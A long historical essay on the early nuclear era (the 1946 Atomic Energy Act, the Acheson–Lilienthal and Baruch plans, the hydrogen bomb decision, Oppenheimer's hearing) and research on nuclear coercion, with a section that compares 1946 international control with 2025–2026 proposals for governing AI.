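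They did not feel free at the time, though. Frisch later explained that the idea was reasonably obvious and that some German had very probably had it too. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Given what they knew, it is hard to blame them, and demanding a bargain over future use would have seemed strange in the middle of a war.

The German programme gives some idea of how much physicists' advocacy mattered. In the spring of 1942 Werner Heisenberg's group in Leipzig measured more neutrons coming out of a small uranium pile than they had put in, which the Americans had not yet achieved. Heisenberg recognised after the war that this had been the time to ask for a much larger programme, and that he and his colleagues had not asked. Ord treats that as a missed chance, but the German army had decided in February that uranium would not affect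 the outcome of the war, and a government short of coal, steel and oil might well have refused. In the United States, Szilard asked for support in 1939 and got $6,000. Oliphant asked in 1941, when he had a British cost estimate and was appealing to a richer country, and within about a year the US army was building factories.

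## 1945–1954: the campaign for international control and the hydrogen bomb decision

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and people wanted to hear them. In October 1945 the army's allies in Congress introduced the May–Johnson Bill, which would have given the armed forces a large say over all atomic work in the United States. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported it. Most rank-and-file scientists opposed it, and that autumn about thirty of them went to Washington to lobby congressmen, give interviews and speak on the radio. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill they preferred, which put civilians in charge.

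The scientists who campaigned for civilian control won most of what they wanted. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, creating the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five civilians, to run the laboratories, plants and bomb production. But the act also gave the military a liaison committee, imposed strict secrecy rules and cut off even Britain from American information. News of Soviet atomic spies had broken that February and turned many people towards the army's side.

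Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied these years for lessons about AI and think the victory had drawbacks. The scientists spent so much of 1946 on the domestic law that they had little time left to examine American plans for international control, the proposal that an international body should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. The fight also divided the parties, and Republicans and conservatives who sided with the military on the act tended to side with it against international control too.

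The public was alarmed but inconsistent. Surveys in September 1945 found that about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have the weapon anyway. The scientists repeatedly said that there was no single secret to keep, with limited success. According to The Nation, their 1946 essay collection *One World or None* became a bestseller and then a short film. George Kennan of the State Department, who met some of the scientists that summer, was less impressed and reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

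### Ownership instead of inspection

Truman committed the United States to international control in November 1945, and in December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject. Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to produce an American plan, and the committee handed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority in Tennessee, chaired the group. The other members were three company executives and Oppenheimer, who taught his colleagues the physics and drafted much of the group's report.

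Under most earlier proposals, nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, started from that idea but unanimously rejected it as the main safeguard. Atomic power and bombs require much of the same work, so an inspector would often have to judge what the operators intended. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want the job, and inspectors who did no research would fail to recognise a new kind of plant. Countries would also suspect one another of cheating, which would give each a reason to cheat.

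The consultants proposed a system that did not depend on judging intentions. A new Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some types of power reactor under licence. Any mine or plutonium reactor outside the Authority would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. Opening a mine would therefore be a "red light" in itself, and nobody would have to wait for proof that the ore was going into a bomb.

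This depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits of it being known in relatively few places. Thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium. A secret programme would also need a long series of large and unusual plants to turn ore into a weapon. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

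A country might still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants did not think guards could stop it. They proposed to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others would have similar facilities on theirs. The plan could not prevent an atomic war between determined enemies, but it would give every country warning and a roughly equal start.

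The weakest technical part of the plan was denaturing, which meant mixing fissile material with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. The consultants relied on this to decide which reactors countries could safely run themselves, though they acknowledged that a country could reverse it with enough effort. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 is useless in a bomb until someone enriches it again, but there is no practical equivalent for plutonium. Doubts arose almost at once, and less than two weeks after the consultants' report came out, a Department of State press notice, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that Groves had gathered leading Manhattan Project scientists to consider how much safety denaturing offered.

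The Acheson–Lilienthal Report left open when the United States would stop making atomic bombs. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the country to stop at the outset.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the new UN commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and insisted on changing it. Williams (2005) recounts that when Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June, he told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a different plan. The comparison below follows Zaidi and Dafoe's account.

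| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The international authority runs them | Private industry runs them, under inspection or licence | No international ownership |
| Violations | The plan gives early warning and other countries decide what to do | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no Security Council veto | Each country's own law sets the penalties, and the veto stays |
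| American bombs | The United States gives them up late in a staged process, on no fixed date | The United States gives them up only once control works | All countries destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, American ignorance of its uranium and of its research. Under the plan, it would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. *Pravda* pointed out that American factories could keep making bombs in the meantime.

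Soviet officials had other reasons to refuse. Inspectors who mapped their plants would supply targets for an attack. The United States and its friends had a majority at the United Nations, so a Soviet physicist advising the delegation expected the Americans to run any controlling body in practice. Gromyko's alternative was no more acceptable to Washington, because the only country with bombs would have had to destroy them first and trust everyone else. Historians think Moscow proposed it largely as propaganda.

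Baruch made removing the veto over sanctions his main issue, which seems to have been a mistake. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction was war, and other countries could go to war whether or not that power had vetoed a resolution. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann said so at the time, but Baruch had told the public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise. In December ten members of the commission voted for his plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

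### Whether any version could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army and expected the United States to stay ahead for years. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

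Inspection was also a problem that better diplomacy could not have fixed. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, so Stalin would not have accepted them.

Some historians put more blame on Baruch. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite for the opposing view, thinks the plan was an obvious propaganda ploy. A history by the Los Alamos National Laboratory contrasts the plan with the original report, which relied more on openness and co-operation than on immediate punishment. Nobody put the original version to Stalin, so we can't know whether he would have accepted it. But it would also have begun with raw materials, sending foreign geologists across the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs and probably went on making them. Baruch's changes made it easier for Stalin to refuse, but he would probably have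 refused the original version too.

Zaidi and Dafoe's scenarios for successful international control are all remote. They include Stalin dying in late 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union having equal forces, and leaders on both sides being far more afraid of an arms race than they were. Zaidi and Dafoe concede that they know much less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking.

### What AI scholars take from 1946, and the proposals of 2025 and 2026

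Zaidi and Dafoe find it surprising that the plan got as far as it did, since it meant that a country with a nuclear monopoly officially proposed to hand its most powerful weapon to an international body. They give four reasons: people believed that the next big war would destroy cities, they had just lived through a terrible war, governments were already building new institutions such as the United Nations, and the scientists had prestige and were organised. But by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating only to keep up appearances.

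A government that wants to use such an opening needs a workable plan early, and the Americans did not have one. Stimson had described the problem to Truman in April 1945, but detailed work began only in January 1946, a few weeks before the spy scandal. Some supporters of international control were also less committed than they seemed. Baruch and his advisers supported it on terms that required few American concessions and were content to have no deal otherwise.

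According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that narrowly targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a powerful monopoly. In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and wants future agreements to make giving it up easier.

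A few people have tried to revive the idea of international control. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), whose study is also in Hatz's review, return to the Acheson–Lilienthal concept and accept that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty. *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* cites both the Baruch and Gromyko plans as models. It attributes their failure to the Security Council veto and proposes that a constituent assembly of governments write the treaty instead.

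*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more detailed proposal, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used to train a model, ban research towards superintelligence, and track AI chips to check compliance. Chips have the role that uranium had in 1946, and a large unregistered cluster would be a warning sign much like an illegal mine. But registered chips would stay in use for permitted AI, and someone would have to verify what they were computing. This is close to the inspection that Oppenheimer's group thought would not be enough on its own.

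AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* deals more directly with the objection about locking in a lead. In its scenario, superintelligence is delayed until 2040, all AI research is published, and dozens of companies around the world are allowed to catch up with the leaders. That would remove one Soviet complaint of 1946, but the leading country would have to give up much more than the United States would have under Baruch's plan.

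In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay that looked like the kind of proposal Boudreaux and colleagues had warned about. It called for the AI industry to slow down and for Washington to seek international limits with China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also asked the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed that weekend to work together to restrain the pace of development.

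The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* ("China accused US AI companies of stoking confrontation"), which draws on the Washington Post, reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by accusing American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives". The state-run Global Times wrote that the companies' real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. China's minister of state security complained that some countries used national security as a pretext for denying others advanced technology.

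This fits Boudreaux and colleagues' prediction, but it is a weak test because the US government had offered China nothing. President Trump rejected the slowdown on the same Monday as the foreign ministry. In February his technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, according to Origo's *ENSZ főtitkár* (2026) ("UN Secretary-General"). In 1946 the government that led in the technology proposed international control, whereas in 2026 the companies did. Later that September, the heads of major AI firms asked the United Nations to set controls on what they were building, ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported.

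Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow the AI race"), sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI. He proposes an international standards body, modelled partly on the boards that govern global finance.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials expected one. Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and others wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then usually called the Super. The AEC consulted its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, and eight of them met at the end of October.

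The eight advisers recommended more reactors, more fissile material and atomic weapons for the battlefield. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but they all advised against the crash programme. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the weapon should never be produced, because it could destroy an area 20 to 100 times as large as existing bombs could. Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further and called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

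The committee also argued on military grounds that if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb and used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Oppenheimer later added that the United States had more to lose from a world with such weapons because more of its people lived in big cities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. They thought it would be intolerable for an enemy to have the weapon when the United States did not, and called giving it up "foolhardy altruism".

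The AEC's commissioners voted three to two against the crash programme. Truman then asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, to advise him, and on 31 January 1950 they recommended going ahead. Lilienthal tried to explain his doubts, but Truman cut him short, and the meeting lasted about seven minutes. Truman announced the decision the same day. His adviser Sidney Souers said later that Truman had made up his mind at the beginning and that the White House had wanted to show the country an orderly process.

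The scientists' petition never reached Truman in 1945. In 1949 an official committee of eminent advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, and a majority of the Atomic Energy Commission agreed, but Truman went ahead anyway. Access to the president was therefore not enough. The scientists had won civilian control of atomic energy in 1946, but the president was the most senior civilian, and he agreed with the generals. He could also find leading physicists on either side, as Stimson had in 1945.

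The best argument for Truman's decision is that a Soviet group that included Andrei Sakharov had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness and gone ahead anyway. His account makes it hard to believe that American restraint alone would have stopped the Soviet programme.

Herbert York, a physicist who later directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States did not need to hurry to build a hydrogen bomb, because it could have waited for a Soviet test and then caught up without serious danger. The first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested in August 1953, had a yield of about 400,000 tonnes of TNT, less than the pure fission bomb of about 500,000 tonnes that the United States had tested the previous November. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb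 of the modern two-stage type until November 1955. Truman's announcement that the United States would pursue the hydrogen bomb may also have sped up the Soviet program, since the Soviet government ordered an intensified effort within a month. York's case looks persuasive on the military balance, although he knew about Soviet progress that Truman could not see at the time.

Rabi never forgave Truman for announcing the programme before anyone knew how to build the weapon. The design Teller was promoting in 1949 did not work, but in early 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that did. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition. He explained in 1954 that when something is "technically sweet", "you go ahead and do it", and he doubted that the committee would have written in the same tone if it had known of the new design. For Oppenheimer at least, the 1949 advice therefore looks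 less like a settled moral position.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in 1952 but remained a government consultant with a security clearance. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. That December Kenneth Nichols, who had passed on Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the AEC's general manager, sent Oppenheimer a list of charges. Most concerned his ties to Communist friends and relatives before and during the war. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and had discouraged other scientists from working on it after Truman's decision.

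A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer had to admit that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about an approach from a friend with Soviet contacts. Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June, a day before the clearance was due to expire, the AEC's commissioners voted four to one to uphold the result. They cited his character and associations and said they did not hold his opinions on the bomb against him. The only scientist in each group dissented.

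The hearing was partly a punishment for Oppenheimer's unwelcome advice, as people often describe it. The charges included one about the hydrogen bomb, and Lewis Strauss, who had wanted the crash programme in 1949, was by then the AEC's chairman. But Truman's administration had kept Oppenheimer in his post for more than two years after the decision, and the others who gave the same advice kept their clearances. Rabi, who had called the weapon evil, succeeded him as chairman of the advisory committee. Oppenheimer was vulnerable because he also had a record of left-wing associations, had lied to security officers and had made a powerful enemy of Strauss.

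## How the bomb changed coercion between states, 1945 to today

While the scientists argued over whether to build bigger bombs, other people were working out what a country could do with the ones it had. Bernard Baruch expected the bomb to make other governments give way to the United States. "America can get what it wants if she insists on it," he said. He reasoned that the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not have one for a long time. *Roundtable XI-15* by Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2020), a set of reviews of a book on nuclear threats, quotes this remark. We can judge roughly how far he was right from the crises since then.

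### Brodie and Schelling on what the bomb is for

Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, thought the bomb would be useful mainly for preventing attacks. The American military had existed chiefly to win wars, Brodie (1946) wrote in *Implications for Military Policy*, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. He argued that a country gains nothing worth having if it destroys its enemy's cities a few hours before losing its own. Retaliation doesn't have to be certain, in his view, since a good chance of it should be enough to deter an attacker.

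Brodie thought it would make little difference if one side had more bombs, because the stronger side would still suffer incalculable destruction. A monopoly was more dangerous, since its holder could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation. He expected the American monopoly to be short, and worried more that a country would gain one by secretly breaking an international ban.

Twenty years later, Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguished brute force, which a state uses to take what it wants, from the power to hurt, which it uses to make someone hand it over to avoid pain. For most of history, an army had to beat the opposing army before it could do the most harm to the people that army protected, but a state with bombers and missiles can destroy an enemy's cities without first winning the war. In the 1960s, people believed that the Soviet Union could destroy much of Chicago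 but not capture it.

The power to hurt is awkward to use, though, because hurting people gains nothing directly. The threat has to get them to do something, so they must understand what the threatener wants and believe that complying will spare them. An army can also block an equal army, but being able to hurt an enemy still leaves a country exposed to being hurt itself.

Once both superpowers had large arsenals, starting a nuclear war over West Berlin would have been suicidal, so the other side had good reason not to believe a threat to do it. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never choose nuclear war can still make one more likely, for example by putting bombers on alert or stopping ships at sea, where a nervous officer might open fire. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly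 threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where the ground is loose, and wait for the other to give in.

How dangerous this is depends partly on whether the weapons can survive a surprise attack. In the 1950s most American bombers sat on a limited number of known airfields, and Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, a think tank that advised the air force, argued that a surprise attack could destroy many of them on the ground. A hundred missiles that an enemy cannot find deter an attack better than a thousand that it can destroy before they are launched. When both sides can retaliate after being attacked, which is called a second-strike capability, leaders in a crisis have time to think. Strategists call this arrangement stable, but they mean only that nobody gains by starting a nuclear war, and it might even make smaller wars look safer.

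### A test for nuclear threats

A short calculation shows when such a threat can succeed. The analyst Daniel Ellsberg worked out a version of it in 1959.

Suppose a challenger demands something that would be worth *G* to it, and that the target would lose *S* by giving it up. War would cost the challenger *C* and the target *T*, each measured against getting its own way peacefully. Let *p* be the probability that the crisis ends in war. The challenger will press its demand only if the expected cost of war, *pC*, is no more than its gain:

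*p* ≤ *G* / *C*

The target will concede only if its own expected cost, *pT*, is greater than what it has to give up:

*p* > *S* / *T*

Some level of risk meets both conditions only if

*G* / *C* > *S* / *T*

The ratio of the challenger's stake to what it would lose in a war must therefore be larger than the same ratio for the target. Each ratio compares a country's stake with its own loss, so there is no need to compare American suffering with Soviet suffering. The numbers below are invented.

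| Situation | Highest risk the challenger will run (*G*/*C*) | Risk above which the target concedes (*S*/*T*) | Can the threat succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal arsenals, a border province | 10/1,000 = 1% | 20/1,000 = 2% | No |
| Only the challenger has the bomb, same province | 10/50 = 20% | 20/1,000 = 2% | Yes, at a risk between 2% and 20% |
| Only the challenger has the bomb, the target's heartland | 20/50 = 40% | 600/1,000 = 60% | No |
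| Equal arsenals, the target's heartland | 20/1,000 = 2% | 600/1,000 = 60% | No |

When the arsenals are equal, both sides would suffer the same losses, so the side that cares more about the province prevails. This is usually the side that already holds it. Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, cites psychological research showing that people take more risks to keep what they have than to gain something new. If the province were worth 30 to the challenger, its limit would rise to 3 per cent and the threat could succeed. Doubling the damage to both sides would halve both limits but would not change which side gives way.

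A nuclear monopoly looks very powerful on this test, at least for moderate demands. A state defending its heartland can still hold out against one, because it would lose so much by conceding.

Passing the test does not guarantee success, because the challenger also has to create the risk and get the target to believe in it. If the target thinks nobody would use an atomic bomb over a border province, then *p* is close to zero and the target can ignore the threat. Each side also has to guess the other's stakes, and may guess wrong.

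### The record of compellent threats

In *Standoffs*, the American political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) tested whether nuclear-armed states get their way more often. They used a list of 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, each a demand backed by a threat of force. Some threats came from several countries at once, so the list yields 242 pairs of challenger and target. They count a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. The ultimatum to Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War is therefore a failure, even though the United States and its allies won the war.

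The strict definition matters because earlier studies often used lists of international crises, and about 85 per cent of the crises in one such list involved no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages in the Congo, and the list records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because Moscow had denounced the operation.

Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for challengers without nuclear weapons. When the challenger had the bomb and the target did not, the success rate was 16 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in all other cases. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant. Nuclear states did no better under looser definitions of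 success.

They also studied 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995. Perkovich reports that nuclear-armed states won concessions 35 per cent of the time and other states 36 per cent of the time.

The list has only ten successes by nuclear-armed states, and most have little to do with nuclear weapons. Three come from a single event in 1994, when the United States, Britain and France made Bosnian Serb forces withdraw heavy guns from around Sarajevo. Two are Soviet threats against Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956, though scholars mostly credit American economic pressure for the British and French withdrawal. Of the other five, only the Cuban missile crisis involved even an implied nuclear threat.

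Matthew Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger drew a different conclusion from the same list in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014), which answered an earlier study. Counting only threats since 1945, they found 10 successes in 49 attempts by nuclear states, or 20 per cent, and 16 in 69 by other states, or 23 per cent. (The tables in *Standoffs* list 51 attempts by nuclear states, but the rate still rounds to 20 per cent.)

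The two success rates for non-nuclear states, 32 and 23 per cent, differ because Sechser and Fuhrmann's higher figure includes threats going back to 1918, while the other starts in 1945. If both counts draw on the same cases, roughly 37 per cent of threats before 1945 succeeded, probably in part because Germany and the Soviet Union were then taking territory from small neighbours by ultimatum. Comparing nuclear and non-nuclear states over the same period removes most of the gap between them. There is therefore good evidence that nuclear weapons did not make threats more successful, but only weak evidence that they made them less so.

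Kroenig and his colleagues accept that the success rates are about equal, but argue that nuclear states gain by trying more often. Nuclear states made a threat about once in every 1,000 opportunities, against once in 16,000 for other states. That could be an advantage, but 69 attempts at the lower rate imply about 1.1 million opportunities, which must include a great many pairs of countries with no quarrel and no way of reaching each other. The nuclear states also include the countries with the most soldiers, ships and foreign interests, and these countries would probably have made more threats anyway. Sechser and Fuhrmann modelled which states make threats and found that nuclear states were no more likely to do so.

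Kroenig and his colleagues also found that no nuclear state had ever threatened a country that had more warheads than it did. But their list leaves out the Soviet ultimatums over West Berlin in 1958 and 1961, when Nikita Khrushchev demanded that the Western powers leave the city although the American arsenal was much larger.

### Counting explicit nuclear threats

Most of these cases did not involve nuclear threats. South Africa had nuclear weapons when it told Lesotho in 1985 to stop supporting anti-apartheid fighters, but it is hard to believe anyone expected it to use them. *Compelling with the Bomb*, a 2024 draft by Downes and Glaser, found no nuclear signal in 44 of 50 compellent threats by nuclear-armed states. The statistics therefore test whether owning the bomb helps in ordinary disputes, and they can't show much about what happens when a country threatens to use it.

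Sechser and Fuhrmann separately studied 19 crises involving explicit nuclear threats. In their book, they count nine as failures and describe the other ten as widely regarded as successes. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Think Again*, re-examined those ten and found no unequivocal evidence of successful nuclear coercion in any of them. Some reviewers misreport these results. A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, which has the same title as the book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, gives the threats a success rate of 10 in 19. Nina Tannenwald of Brown University, in the roundtable, also counts ten successes. She treats the 19 crises as part of the 210 threats, but they are a separate set, which includes a North Korean threat from 2013.

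Downes and Glaser count ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, excluding threats that were really deterrent. They judge three to have succeeded: the United States against Japan in 1945, the United States against the Soviet Union in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. The failures include the Berlin ultimatums and an alert that President Nixon ordered in 1969 to get Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. Nixon hid the alert from the American public, and the Soviet government could not tell what it was supposed to do in response.

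Three out of ten is too small a sample to establish a rate, and Downes and Glaser focus more on why the outcomes are hard to predict. States choose whether to enter a crisis and whether to stay in it. A target that cares little about the issue, or is much weaker, will usually give in early, and a challenger in that position won't start a crisis. The states still involved when one makes a nuclear threat are likely to be evenly matched, so the size of their arsenals no longer predicts who will win. Similarly, height is a great advantage in basketball, but it predicts success much less well among professionals, because short players had to be exceptional in other ways to reach that level.

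The exception is a surprise nuclear threat, because the target has not already taken the challenger's arsenal into account. A large nuclear advantage should then help the challenger. Downes and Glaser keep this division between selection and surprise in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026). The reasoning is convincing, but ten threats are too few to test it well. Only one case, the Soviet dispute with China, followed the full path of step-by-step escalation.

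Selection could also hide successful coercion if weak states concede before anyone threatens them. Downes and Glaser doubt that this happens often, because a concession large enough to matter would be visible, and a target can usually wait for a threat before conceding. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at disputes in which one side acquired the bomb partway through, where any sudden concession would be visible, and found no sign that the bomb gave that side an advantage.

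### Japan's surrender in 1945

The first attempt at nuclear compellence, against Japan in 1945, is also the best candidate for a successful one. After Hiroshima, President Truman publicly threatened Japan with more atomic attacks unless it accepted the Allied terms. Japan could not retaliate and had not known that the bomb existed. It announced its surrender nine days later.

But the Soviet Union had also invaded Japanese-held Manchuria early on 9 August, a few hours before the bombing of Nagasaki. Until then Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow, which was still neutral, would help them negotiate better terms. The invasion ended that hope and opened a second front.

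Historians disagree about whether the atomic bomb or the Soviet attack did more to bring about Japan's surrender. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack. The six men who directed the war did not meet as a council until 9 August, three days after Hiroshima but only hours after the Soviet invasion began. Richard Frank gives more weight to the bomb. The emperor reportedly told his foreign minister on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that the war had to end. The emperor's statements support both views. He mentioned a cruel new bomb in his broadcast of 15 August, but in his message to the armed forces two days later he mentioned the Soviet entry into the war and not the bomb.

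Downes and Glaser think it may be impossible to separate the two causes but that the bomb played at least a significant part, which seems right. But Japan had already lost most of its navy, dozens of its cities had burned, and the United States had dropped two atomic bombs on it. Even then the six men split three to three over what terms to demand, and the emperor had to decide. If this was compellence, it took much more than a threat, and it worked on a country that was already losing badly.

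### The American monopoly and the Berlin blockade

The four years after Japan's surrender, when only the United States had the bomb, are the closest thing in nuclear history to the decisive strategic advantage that writers on AI discuss. The United States gained surprisingly little from its monopoly. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, built its own bomb and put communist governments in power across Eastern Europe.

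In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the same type that had bombed Hiroshima, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade continued for almost a year while Allied aircraft fed the city. Stalin lifted it in May 1949, when the airlift was clearly working and a Western counter-blockade was hurting East Germany. The bomb may have helped deter Soviet forces from shooting down the aircraft, but it did not end the blockade.

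One objection is that the American monopoly was weaker than it looked. In mid-1948 the United States had about 50 bombs, stored in parts, and few aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe. War would therefore have harmed the Soviet Union less, and the United States and its allies more, than people imagined.

Another explanation is that Truman hardly tried to coerce other states with the bomb. *Standoffs* lists no compellent threats by the United States between 1945 and 1960, so the 16 per cent success rate for monopolists comes from other cases, such as Israel's threats against Lebanon. Truman implied in his memoirs that a blunt message had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946. In a later version of the story, he had given Andrei Gromyko 48 hours and threatened to drop the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that no such threat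 was ever made to anyone. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to use the threat of war to make Stalin accept international control.

The episode shows that a government with a monopoly can decide not to exploit it, even while its main rival is building the same weapon. It therefore can't show that a ruthless government in the same position would have failed.

### The nuclear taboo

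Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, even against enemies that could not retaliate with one. The United States lost in Vietnam without using one, and Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982 with conventional weapons. Scholars call the norm against first use of nuclear weapons the "nuclear taboo."

Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear threats rarely compel anyone. First, conventional forces can usually achieve the same goal, and nuclear weapons are useless for rescuing hostages or holding a town. Second, the state making the threat rarely has its own survival at stake. Third, a state that used the bomb to coerce another could expect sanctions, lost allies and a rush by other states to arm themselves. Tannenwald, who wrote a well-known book on the nuclear taboo, argues in the roundtable by Trager and colleagues that this expected backlash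 matters most and depends on people seeing nuclear use as illegitimate. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that other states might also punish the user out of self-interest, to discourage future nuclear blackmail.

Either way, the backlash adds to what the challenger would lose, even if the target has no bomb. Suppose the backlash raises the monopolist's loss in the table from 50 to 1,000. The highest risk the monopolist will run over the province then falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, and the threat fails just as it would between equals. This is probably the best explanation of why a monopoly has not helped, and the result could change if governments stopped expecting a backlash.

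Downes and Glaser are less sure that the taboo would hold under pressure. Governments that claimed to spare civilians have bombed them deliberately when desperate to win or to save their own soldiers. Nuclear-armed states have almost never been that desperate since 1945, so their restraint has not been severely tested.

### Cuba in 1962 and China in 1969

The Cuban missile crisis is the most famous success for a nuclear threat, but the details weaken the example. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. On 24 October it moved its nuclear forces to their second-highest state of alert, which Downes and Glaser list as the nuclear threat. But they also report that Khrushchev had decided to withdraw the missiles before he heard of the alert. He feared that the Americans were about to invade Cuba and that the fighting would turn nuclear. His fear fits Schelling's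 theory well, since neither leader wanted a nuclear war and several incidents during the crisis might have started one anyway.

The larger American arsenal did not make Kennedy feel safe, because the damage from even a few Soviet weapons on American cities would have far outweighed the benefit of removing the missiles from Cuba. So he made concessions too. Kyle Beardsley of Duke University adds in the roundtable that the result depends on where the story starts. If it starts before the Soviet missiles arrived, the Soviet Union was the challenger, and it got American missiles out of Turkey and a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba.

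Kennedy also had overwhelming conventional forces close to Cuba. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional pressure can succeed in a nuclear crisis if the challenger has a strong ability to retaliate and an effective option that stays below certain thresholds of escalation. The blockade seems to have been such an option.

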